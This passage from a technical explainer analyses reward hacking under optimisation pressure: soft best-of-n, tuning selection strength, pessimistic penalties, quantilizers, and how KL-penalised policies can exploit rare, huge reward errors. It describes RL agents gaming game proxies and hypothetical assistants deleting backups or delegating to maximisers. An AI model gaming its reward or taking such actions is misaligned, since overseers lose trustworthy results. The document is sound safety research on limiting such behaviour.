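Ordinary best-of-n always picks A and gets a true value of 0. Softer selection averages 0.18 at β = 4 and 0.52 at β = 1. A random choice would average 0.25, less than selection at β = 1, so the scores are still worth using. Softer selection does worse than best-of-n when the verifier is right. If A's true value were 2.0, best-of-n would get 2.0, while softer selection would average 1.94 at β = 4 and only 1.58 at β = 1.

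Softening also limits how far selection can move the model. As n grows with β fixed, soft best-of-n approaches a distribution in which each output's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(β × score). Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation*, prove that for any n, the KL divergence of soft best-of-n from the base model is no larger than that of this limiting distribution.

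They also show how to use the selection chances alone to estimate an upper bound on the divergence. The estimate is log n minus the entropy of the chances (a measure of how evenly they are spread), averaged over many sets of candidates. The four actions above would contribute 0.34 nats at β = 1 and 1.01 at β = 4. The bound can be loose. For ordinary best-of-four it is 1.39 nats, while the exact divergence is 0.64.

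On the robots, Khattar and colleagues divided the scores by their typical spread, kept n at 75, and tried β at 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. With the under-responsive arm, β = 16 raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the over-responsive arm, β = 8 raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains were smaller with position errors, where β = 2 raised safe completion from 44.5% to 45.8% and cut violations from 9.8% to 8.2%.

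The researchers tried four settings on the same tasks and highlight these. Each completion rate also has a standard error of about two percentage points, so gains of four points are encouraging but not conclusive. Very soft selection, at β = 0.5, lost most of the benefit of the verifier. No single β was best for every flaw, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with the verifier cannot tell which to use.

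Khattar and colleagues also fitted new weights for safety and progress in the score, using results from the accurate simulator, and applied them with soft selection. This reversed the decline on the hardest tasks with people, where safe completion rose from 80% at n = 30 to 86% at n = 75. But fitting the weights did not work in general. With the under-responsive arm, the new weights lowered safe completion on 57 held-out tasks from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With position errors, the fitted weight on safety was zero, so the robot chose its actions by predicted progress alone.

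### Tuning the strength of selection

If the trouble comes from selecting too hard, a developer can try to find the point where true utility peaks and stop there. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with a method called HedgeTune. It needs a sample of answers that have both a proxy score and a true score, and it replaces each proxy score with its rank u. The average true reward under best-of-n is then the integral of r(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹, where r(u) is the true reward at rank u and n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the density derived earlier. HedgeTune looks for the n at which the derivative of this average is zero:

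∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + n log u) uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0

For soft best-of-n, the method keeps n fixed and tunes β. It raises β as long as a higher proxy rank still goes with a higher true reward among the candidates likely to be picked, and stops where the average covariance between the two is zero.

In a made-up example from the paper, the value r(u) of an answer at percentile u of the proxy is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), so the best answers are at about the 92nd percentile and those at the very top are worthless. On a scale where the best possible answer is worth 1, a single sample averages 0.19. With best-of-n, the average peaks at 0.68 when n is 12 or 13 and falls to 0.32 when n is 80.

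Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded true reward. That seems too strong. Suppose the only good answers are those the proxy ranks between the top 10% and the top 1%, and between the top 0.1% and the top 0.01%. The chance of selecting a good answer is then 73% at n = 25, 28% at n = 230 and 70% at n = 2,500. There is a single peak when true quality rises with proxy rank and then falls once. With less regular proxies, a developer who stops at the first peak may miss a better one, and a peak at large n may come after a range of n where the average true reward is lower.

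The first test used 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, all written by a small Pythia model. The researchers deliberately corrupted the proxy at the top of its range. When they corrupted only the top 5%, tuned soft selection scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached roughly 50.

A more realistic test used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the true scores, and models with 44 million parameters served as proxies. Where the true score rose and then fell, soft selection with a well-chosen β matched the peak of best-of-n and then stayed nearly level. In some runs the true score fell from the start, so the base model did best with no selection at all.

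The method's main requirement is true scores for a calibration sample. A developer can get them from people or from a judge too expensive for everyday use. The resulting setting is an average over that sample, so it may be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

A pessimistic method marks down answers whose scores may be wrong. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, explain when this should help. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the base model's outputs. Best-of-n makes any output at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the selected answer is at most nε², and the typical error is at most √n × ε. If scores run from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.1 for 4 samples and 0.5 for 100.

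Too few samples are also a problem, because they may not include a good answer. The number needed depends on coverage, which is how readily the base model produces good answers. Huang and colleagues measure coverage with C, the average density ratio of a good policy relative to the base model. A large C means good answers are rare. Ignoring constants and logarithms, their guarantee is best when n is about (C/ε) to the power 2/3.

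They prove that even with the best n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be as large as ε to the power 2/3, while a better method can reduce it to an amount proportional to ε. For ε = 0.001, again ignoring constants, the shortfall would be 0.01 for best-of-n and 0.001 for the better method.

Their own method chooses each output's density ratio directly. The ratio is zero for outputs that score below a cut-off t and (score − t)/c for the rest, where c sets how cautious the method is and t is chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Above the cut-off, the ratio therefore rises linearly with the score, whereas in the limit of soft best-of-n it rises exponentially. If the four robot actions above were the only possible ones and equally likely, c = 1 would give t = 0 and chances of 50%, 37.5%, 12.5% and 0. The average true value would be 0.63, although the overrated action would still be chosen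 half the time.

The algorithm estimates t from n samples, then draws new ones and accepts each with a probability that depends on its score. Once n is large enough, further samples only bring the result closer to the same target distribution, so the guarantee no longer worsens with n. The ideal c is about ε/√C, but a developer rarely knows ε or C. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the accuracy of the pessimistic method held steady.

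Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that method too conservative and report that it struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n. (Block worked on both papers.) Their alternative assesses each answer separately. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers from the base model. The network predicts badly on unfamiliar answers, so a large error is a warning. They then pick the candidate with the highest score − λ × prediction error, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

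They tested this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and up to 512 samples, training the small network only on GSM8K problems. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
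| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty reduced the decline on every test but didn't remove it, although the paper's text describes the improvement on GSM8K as steady. On the two harder tests, the best rule was to choose the most familiar answer without using the reward model.

Some of the penalty's benefit may come from demoting badly formatted answers. In one example, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. The penalty would also demote an unusual answer that happened to be right.

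The small network is trained only on typical prompts and the model's own responses to them, so its training needs no correct answers. The size of the penalty still has to suit the reward model. On GSM8K, the best setting tried gave 81.0% at n = 512, while a weak penalty gave 72.5%, barely better than no penalty. Making the small network more accurate did not always help, because it could then also predict the features of unfamiliar answers and so gave less warning.

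### Where harm began

The KL divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. For the robots, this limit applies to a single choice, and the divergences add up over an episode, so forty choices at n = 30 could come to 97 nats.

| Study and setting | Where results got worse | KL divergence (nats, at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Khattar and colleagues, all tasks, flawed verifiers | Still better at n = 75 than at n = 1 | 3.3 per choice |
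| Khattar and colleagues, hardest tasks with people, over-responsive arm | Between n = 30 and n = 75 | 2.4 to 3.3 per choice |
| Khattar and colleagues, banana task, under-responsive arm | Between n = 5 and n = 50 | 0.8 to 2.9 per choice |
| Khalaf and colleagues, made-up example | Above n = 13 | 1.6 |
| Khalaf and colleagues, trained proxies | Varied, and from the start in the worst runs | 0 in the worst runs |
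| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K, reward model alone | Before n = 512 | 5.2 |

Huang and colleagues' threshold depends on C and ε, so it isn't a fixed number. In the robot experiments with n = 75, soft selection with β = 16 did better than always taking the top candidate for the under-responsive arm, as did β = 8 for the over-responsive arm and β = 2 with position errors.

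## Quantilizers: sampling from the top fraction of human-like actions

The softer selection rules in the previous section work well only if the developer knows something about the proxy's faults, such as its typical error or the true scores of a sample of answers. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that needs no such knowledge, which MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, calls quantilization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of human-like actions. The choice of q sets in advance a limit on how much more likely any action can become, including excellent ones.

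### The rule

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, such as the probabilities with which people would take each action, and a proxy reward. It then works in three steps:

1. Rank the actions by proxy reward.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions passed have a total base probability of q.
3. Pick one of them at random, in proportion to its base probability.

With q = 1, the system imitates people. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that takes the highest-scoring action anyone would take.

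Suppose a company asks an assistant to cut its cloud-computing bill, and the proxy reward is the monthly saving.

| Action | Saving | People | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the backups | $10,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Move to cheaper servers | $6,000 | 5.9% | 59% | 90% |
| Switch machines off at night | $4,000 | 14% | 40% | 0 |
| Ask for a discount | $1,000 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Change nothing | $0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

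At q = 0.1, the first two actions take up 6 of the available 10 percentage points. Switching machines off at night gets the other 4, so its probability of being chosen is 40% after scaling up.

Suppose deleting the backups has a hidden cost of $100,000. People save $1,224 on average and lose $100 to the hidden cost, a net gain of $1,124. The 0.1-quantilizer nets $4,240. The 0.01-quantilizer saves more, $6,400, but its hidden cost averages $10,000, so it loses $3,600 overall. A maximiser always deletes the backups and loses $90,000 overall.

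The top fraction is a fraction of probability, not of the number of actions. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introductory forum post, wondered whether an AI could fill the top of the list with thousands of variants of one dangerous action. This wouldn't help the AI, because the variants' total probability is only the probability that a person would choose any of them.

### Why the cap holds, and why no other rule does better

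Let D(a) be the base probability of action a, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions above the cut-off have Q(a) = D(a)/q, and actions below it have Q(a) = 0. An action that straddles the cut-off gets the remaining probability, which is less than D(a)/q. So the density ratio Q(a)/D(a) never exceeds 1/q.

If each action a has a hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is the sum of Q(a)c(a) over all actions. Since each Q(a) is at most D(a)/q, this sum is at most 1/q times the sum of D(a)c(a), which is the expected cost of imitating people. A 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 10 times that of its base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's at most 100 times. This bound holds even if the designer doesn't know which actions are costly. It also applies to the probability of a disaster, which is the expected cost when c(a) is 1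 for disastrous actions and 0 for the rest.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee earns more proxy reward. A rule that limits every possible hidden cost to 1/q times the human level must keep every density ratio at or below 1/q, because a cost that fell only on an action with a higher ratio would exceed the limit. Under that cap, the quantilizer earns the most proxy reward because it gives the highest-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to one. Any other allocation could earn more by moving probability from a lower-scoring action to a higher-scoring one that is still below its cap.

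If a developer knows only that the hidden cost is never negative and is low on average under the base policy, quantilizing is the best available response. One commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of the work, since developers already keep models close to a safe base by other means.

The theorem also explains why a quantilizer chooses at random. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, asks why it should not sample between the 90th and 99th percentiles, or always take the action at the 99th. Sampling between those percentiles uses 9% of the base probability, so the cap rises from 10 to about 11. This small increase is acceptable if the worst actions are known to be at the very top, but it weakens the guarantee if they could be anywhere. Always taking one action is far riskier.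 If people take that action once in a million decisions, its density ratio is a million, and the hidden cost could rise by the same factor.

### Choosing q

Suppose people cause a certain disaster once in 10 million decisions, and the developer can tolerate one in 10,000. That is a 1,000-fold increase, so 1/q must be at most 1,000 and q at least 0.001.

That tolerance is a rate per decision, so a system that makes a million decisions a day could still cause 100 disasters a day. If the developer instead wants the chance of any disaster over 1,000 decisions to stay below one in 10,000, the chance per decision must stay below about one in 10 million. That is the human rate, so q must be 1, which rules out any optimisation.

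When harm comes in degrees, the developer can weigh it against the reward. If people's actions have an average hidden harm of k, the quantilizer's average true utility is at least its average proxy reward minus k/q. The table below is calculated on the assumption that scores follow a normal distribution. Everything is measured in standard deviations of the score, with the human average set to zero.

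| q | Average score | Guarantee if k = 0.01 | Guarantee if k = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1.67 | −7.3 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | −6.6 | −97 |

Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible hidden harm by ten but raises the score by less each time. Lowering q from 0.01 to 0.001 raises it by only 0.7 standard deviations. The guarantee describes the worst case, in which every harmful action scores near the top. If harmful actions are spread evenly through the ranking, lowering q doesn't make them more common among the sampled actions.

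A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is ln(1/q), as long as no action straddles the cut-off. This is 2.3 nats at q = 0.1 and 6.9 nats at q = 0.001. Limiting only the KL divergence to this value would still allow probability ratios much larger than 1/q for rare actions, as a later section describes.

### Best-of-n comes close

Best-of-n never gives an answer a density ratio above n, so it has the same cap on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q = 1/n. In the deleted-test example, which used 1,000 answers, the ratio of about 950 was close to the maximum of 1,000.

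A 0.01-quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, while the best of 100 samples comes from the top 1% only about 63% of the time. With normally distributed scores, the quantilizer averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean and best-of-100 averages 2.51. The quantilizer's average is higher, as the theorem requires, but only slightly. The quantilizer's KL divergence is also about one nat larger.

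As a middle course, a developer can draw 1,000 answers, keep the ten with the highest scores, and pick one at random. Each of the 1,000 draws has at most a one-in-ten chance of being picked, however high it scores, so no answer becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the original model. This cap is exact, and the method is closer to a true 0.01-quantilizer than best-of-100 is.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) finds that in best-of-n, the effect of one more sample on true utility depends mainly on how true utility changes with the score near the quantile 1 − 1/n. The matching quantilizer has its cut-off at the same quantile. At n = 100, another sample helps if answers around the 99th percentile still get better as their scores rise, and hurts if they get worse.

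People disagree about how practical quantilizers are. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design, and a comment in Forethought's newsletter calls training one an open problem. A commenter on *Explained Simply Quantilizers* thinks one shouldn't be hard to build from a language model, but would probably perform too poorly to use. The difficulty depends largely on the task. For single answers, a developer can sample from the base model, estimate the score at the cut-off, and discard everything below it. With q = 0.001, this takes about 1,000 draws per answer. For long projects, each draw would have to be a whole plan, and the proxy would have to predict how each plan turns out.

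### When hidden value can be good as well as bad

Taylor's guarantee assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can only make things worse. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, drops that assumption. He defines true utility as the proxy reward plus a hidden value, which may be positive or negative. The demonstrations are adequate if their average hidden value is at least −k, meaning that people may leave things out of their instructions but mostly get them right in practice. He then looks for the rule with the highest guaranteed true utility.

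| Hidden value of an action | Best rule | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|
| At most c | Quantilizing | Quantilizer's average proxy reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q |
| At least −c | Imitation or optimisation | The larger of the human average proxy reward − k and the highest proxy reward − c |
| Unlimited both ways | Imitation | Human average proxy reward − k |

In the first row, setting c = 0 gives Taylor's result. If c is positive, hidden benefits in the demonstrations can mask hidden harms. With k = 1 and q = 0.1, raising c from 0 to 1 increases the guaranteed limit on loss from 10 to 19. Imitation is quantilizing with q = 1, and it is the best choice when the proxy reward rises too slowly, as q falls, to outweigh the added risk.

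The second row describes tasks where an action can do only limited harm but might do unlimited good. In the worst case, the actions a quantilizer drops are the valuable ones, and every action it keeps loses c. A maximiser could also lose c, but it has the highest proxy reward, so its guarantee is better than the quantilizer's. If c is large, imitation has a better guarantee than either. Carey's theorem as worded puts every rule below both the maximiser's guarantee and imitation's, but his proof supports only the weaker claim that no rule beats the better of the two.

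The third row leaves no room for optimisation. Suppose people choose equally often between two actions, with hidden values of plus and minus a million. Their average is zero, so they are adequate demonstrators. A system that takes the bad action 60% of the time has an average hidden value of −200,000, and larger stakes could make this average arbitrarily bad. MIRI notes the same weakness when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A quantilizer may multiply the harms by 1/q and lose the benefits that balanced them.

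The case for quantilizing is therefore strongest when the possible benefit has a known limit and the possible harm does not. The assistant cutting a cloud bill fits fairly well, because it could do little for the company beyond saving that money but could destroy a great deal. A system that advises on national policy does not fit, because the possible benefit of its advice has no known limit.

Carey's analysis also covers rules that choose a single action by a weighted sum of proxy reward and resemblance to people. If the range of actions is continuous, each action has a base probability of zero, so a rule that picks just one guarantees no lower limit on that action's true utility. Adding a term for human likeness to the objective doesn't restore the guarantee unless the system also spreads its choices across a range of actions.

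### Three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy reward that a player could exploit. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finishing line. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to move forward without falling. In Video Pinball, an Atari game, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and score indefinitely.

| Game | Proxy reward | True utility | Human episodes | Top 1% |
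|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish quickly | 901 | 9 |
| Hopper | Average forward lean | Distance travelled plus time upright | 3,835 | 38 |
| Video Pinball | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 | 4 |

Carey played Mountain Car himself, shared the Hopper sessions with a student volunteer, and took the pinball games from a public dataset. To make a quantilizer, he ranked whole episodes by proxy reward, kept the top fraction q, and trained a network to imitate them. He compared the quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the episodes and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy. The methods section gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for q, but the results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each.

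The reinforcement learners exploited the proxy in all three games and had low true utility. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners in every game, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. Larger values of q brought little improvement in Hopper, and in the other two games the quantilizers were somewhat worse than the imitator. Carey gives the scores only in a chart. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines therefore holds for the imitator only in Hopper.

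The theory had favoured Video Pinball. Its penalty can never be positive, so it is the only one of the three where hidden value has an upper limit and Taylor's guarantee applies. But that guarantee only limits losses and doesn't ensure gains. In Hopper, people who leaned forward more also tended to do better, so the top episodes by proxy reward were good episodes. This link between proxy reward and quality in human play seems to have mattered more than the guarantee.

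Another weakness of the tests is how little data remained after filtering. At q = 0.01, a pinball quantilizer would have four games to learn from, compared with the imitator's 380. Carey notes that his systems had only samples from the base distribution and that the networks only approximated the quantilizer. Either limitation, rather than quantilizing itself, could explain a poor result, so the experiments don't establish a safe distance from human play. Hopper was still improving at q = 0.01, a distance of 4.6 nats per episode for an ideal quantilizer, while the other two games showed no gain at any q he tried.

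### Many decisions in a row

The cap applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes each decision separately, the caps multiply, because the probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. With q = 0.1, a sequence of ten decisions can become 10 billion (10¹⁰) times as likely as under human control.

This matters when harm depends on a combination of actions. Imagine a trading system that buys or sells one share every minute, as people do with equal probability, and suppose that one particular sequence of 40 trades would crash the market. People would produce that sequence about once in a trillion attempts. A system that applies q = 0.5 to each trade at most doubles that trade's probability, but if the proxy favours the next trade in that sequence every time, the system produces the whole sequence with certainty. A comment on *Why don't quantilizers also cut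 off the upper end of the distribution?* makes the general point that a chain of 100 actions, each at the 99th percentile, is not a 99th-percentile policy and soon leads into situations that people never reach. Programs that search at every move, which a later section covers, have the same problem.

Actions by separate copies of a system can also combine. If 1% of drivers take a narrow street and it jams when more than 5% do, people almost never cause a jam. A navigation assistant with q = 0.1 could send 10% of drivers down it and cause a jam every day, although each recommendation stays within its cap.

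If the decisions are independent and their harms add up, quantilizing each one separately is safe, because the total expected harm is still at most 1/q times the human level. Otherwise, the developer can apply the cap to whole sequences of decisions. The table compares the options for ten independent decisions with normally distributed scores.

| Rule | Cap on a whole sequence | Total gain in score (standard deviations) |
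|---|---|---|
| q = 0.1 for each decision | 10 billion | 17.5 |
| q = 0.79 for each decision | 10 | 3.6 |
| q = 0.1 once, for the whole sequence | 10 | 5.5 |

Choosing among whole sequences gives the best score possible under a cap of 10, but achieves less than a third of the gain from quantilizing each decision separately. That fraction shrinks as the number of decisions grows, falling to a tenth with 100 decisions.

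Vanessa Kosoy proposed a less costly answer in 2018, called quantilal control. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a model with a limited number of states in which the effect of an action depends only on the current state. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty, and the only thing known about the penalties is that they are never negative and average at most 1 under the human policy. Kosoy compares the share of time that a policy spends in each state with the share that the human policy spends there, counting later steps less. The best policy then maximises

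average reward − η × (largest ratio between the two shares)

where η sets the weight of the penalties. With η = 0.05, a policy with an average reward of 1.0 and a largest ratio of 4 has a guaranteed value of 0.8. It beats a policy with a reward of 1.3 and a ratio of 12, whose guaranteed value is 0.7.

The caps no longer multiply, because the ratio applies to time spent in states, not to sequences of actions. Kosoy proved that, with the usual exponential discounting of later steps, the best policy can use the same action probabilities every time it visits a state. A computer can also find a near-best policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Like the original quantilizer, the policy generally has to randomize its actions.

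The method assumes that harm is a property of individual states. In the trading example, it would miss the dangerous sequence if the state recorded only today's price. If the state records the last 40 trades, the method can detect that sequence, which humans would produce with a probability of one in a trillion, and give an enormous penalty to any policy that steers towards it. But the method must then keep track of a trillion possible histories. It also needs a full model of how actions change the state, which nobody has for most real tasks.

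### Ten bits of choice

Another objection, raised by the LessWrong contributor itaibn0 in 2021, is that a quantilizer hardly differs from an ordinary optimiser with a short output. In a fixed, numbered list of random draws from the base distribution, a draw from the top fraction q will usually appear within the first few multiples of 1/q entries, so an optimiser can identify it by its number, using about log₂(1/q) bits plus a small constant. For q = 0.001, log₂(1/q) is about ten bits. Conversely, if short descriptions are common enough in the base distribution, any strategy that an optimiser can describe in ten bits already has a probability of roughly one in a thousand, so a quantilizer with a slightly smaller q does at least as well as the optimiser. Itaibn0 argued that MIRI had already judged limiting an AI's output to be an unsatisfactory way to control it, and concluded that quantilizers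 were a failure.

The first half of the argument correctly measures how much selection a quantilizer does. The second half depends on the base distribution. Ten bits of selection among programs could pick out a very dangerous one if it has a short description, whereas ten bits of selection among human actions can make an action at most about 1,000 times as likely. If people would wipe a customer's database once in a billion decisions, the quantilizer does it at most about once in a million. Each extra bit doubles this limit, so twenty extra bits multiply it by about a million.

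A related worry is that a system which only has to reach a target score could build a maximiser and hand over the task, because a maximiser will usually reach the target. MIRI answers that this is not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people would rarely delegate a task like this, the quantilizer will rarely do so either, however high the score. This depends on people continuing to find it strange to delegate to a powerful optimiser. If the base distribution were drawn from people who do so routinely, it would not protect against this.

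### What people would do, and how often

The calculation of q started from a known human rate of disaster, but nobody knows that rate for rare disasters. If 30,000 recorded decisions contain no disaster, the usual statistical rule puts the rate below three in 30,000, or one in 10,000, with 95% confidence. A developer who can tolerate a rate of one in 10,000 then has no room to let it rise, so q must be 1. Showing that the rate is below one in 10 million takes about 30 million decisions without a disaster.

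The relative guarantee holds despite this objection. A 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times as dangerous as its base distribution, whatever the human rate of disasters is, and careful demonstrators lower that rate. But a developer who needs an absolute limit has to assume a maximum for the human rate, and the data may be unable to support that assumption. The guarantee is also relative to the distribution the quantilizer samples from, which in practice is an imitator's estimate of human behaviour and may overstate the chance of a disaster.

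A more serious limitation is that the cap also applies to useful actions. A commenter on *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* thinks the approach is fine for stacking blocks but not for curing cancer, because a cure would require actions that people are very unlikely to take. If people would write down a working plan for a cure once in a trillion attempts, a quantilizer with q = 0.001 would do so at most once in a billion.

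## KL penalties when the reward has rare, very large errors

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become, and it applies the same limit to every action, including rare ones that would be very good. Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning more often use a KL penalty, which puts no cap on any single action. They maximise the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the base model, so a rare action can become thousands of times as likely if its reward is high enough to outweigh the added penalty. If a few outputs have hugely inflated scores, a model can produce them often enough for them to dominate its average reward while its KL divergence stays close to zero. Suppose that the base model reproduces the human distribution exactly, so that errors in the imitator play no part.

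### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let π₀(x) be the base probability of an output x, π(x) its probability after optimisation, and r(x) its proxy reward. The developer is maximising the average, over the optimised model's outputs, of

r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x))

Now define another distribution,

π\*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives r(x) = β log(π\*(x)/π₀(x)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

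β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is π\*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of steps. Soft best-of-n approaches this distribution as the number of samples grows. Its β multiplies the score, while the β here divides it.

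Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) is the strength of the evidence for x, and π\* is the posterior. Suppose people answer a complaint with an apology 10% of the time, and an apology scores 2 points more than any other reply. At β = 1, the odds of an apology rise by a factor of e², or 7.4, and its probability rises to 45%. At β = 0.5, the probability rises to 86%, and at β = 4 it rises only to 15%. This matches the point *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes, that a strong penalty produces a modest update.

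On this reading, the KL penalty is useful even when the reward is perfect, because without it the best policy always gives the highest-scoring output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and they cite work on translation, summarisation and story generation in which models trained for reward alone lost fluency and variety. They credit the KL penalty with the success of reinforcement learning from human feedback.

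They concede that their account did not explain why reward rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. When rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the formula does give that relation, because π\* gains σ√(2K) at K nats, which is the limit given earlier. But the relation is between the best policies for different values of β, and a training run may not pass through them.

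Nobody can sample from π\* directly, because Z is a sum over every possible output. Reinforcement learning approximates π\* by training the model. Khalaf and colleagues propose a method that needs no training, called best-of-Poisson. It draws a random number from a Poisson distribution, adds one, and takes the highest-reward output from that many samples. If the rewards are uniformly distributed, its KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of π\* for the same average reward.

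### How a huge error can cost almost nothing

The formula for π\* works only if Z is finite. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, exp(r/β) grows faster than the probabilities shrink, so Z is infinite for every β. The objective then has no upper limit, and no best policy exists.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and construct policies that exploit rare, very large errors. They pick a high reward threshold, scale up the probability of every output that scores above it, and scale down the rest evenly. As the threshold rises, a smaller probability of these extreme outputs is enough to produce the same gain in average reward, and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero.

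Suppose the probability of an error above x is 1/x² for any x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then turn up in one output in a million. Raising their total probability to 1% makes them 10,000 times as likely, and the divergence is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats

The average proxy reward rises by at least about 10, because one output in 100 now has an error above 1,000. Raising the threshold makes the gain larger and the divergence smaller.

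| Size of error | Base probability | New probability | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | At least about 10 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0017 | At least about 100 |
| Above 1 billion | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in a million | 0.000027 | At least about 1,000 |

In the last row, all but one in a million of the model's outputs are no better or worse than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that if true utility is light-tailed (its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential), its average cannot end up above the base model's level as the KL divergence goes to zero. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. An earlier Alignment Forum post, *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, adds that nothing is guaranteed if true utility is also heavy-tailed, and that its average could fall without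 limit. With errors like these, even a very small KL divergence does not ensure that a higher score means a better result.

Average utility also leaves out part of the danger. In the first row, one output in 100 is of a kind that people produce once in a million. If those outputs are gibberish, the user loses 1% of the answers, but if they wipe databases, the model does so 10,000 times as often as the people it imitates.

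A real training run may not find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues stress that theirs is only one family of high-scoring policies, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that the model produces, and a run of 100,000 samples will probably not include a one-in-a-million output, though training may reach it gradually by first reinforcing similar, more common outputs.

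They expect more trouble when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, as some do. They imagine a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors in the reward, and how large those errors are. Once the average reward is already large, exploiting errors less often would reduce it a lot, while lowering quality would reduce it very little. A system with a fixed KL target would therefore tend to let quality fall.

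### Light tails and independent errors

The same shift in probability produces a much larger KL divergence when errors are light-tailed. With an exponential tail, where the probability of an error above x is e⁻ˣ, moving 1% of the probability onto errors above 1,000 gives a divergence of about 9.9 nats instead of 0.082. With a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1, the divergence is about 5,000 nats.

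Light-tailed errors guarantee a good result when they are also independent of true utility, but light tails alone are not enough. Write the proxy reward as V + X, where V is true utility and X is the error. Because exp((V + X)/β) equals exp(V/β) times exp(X/β), V and X remain independent under π\* if they are independent under the base model. V then has exactly the distribution it would have if the developer had optimised true utility directly with the same β. Lowering β therefore keeps raising average true utility, and Kwa and colleagues prove that it grows without limit if utility has no maximum. Their theorem as worded covers every light-tailed error, but an exponential tail makes Z infinite once β is small enough, so the result needs tails that fall faster than any exponential, such as those of a normal distribution.

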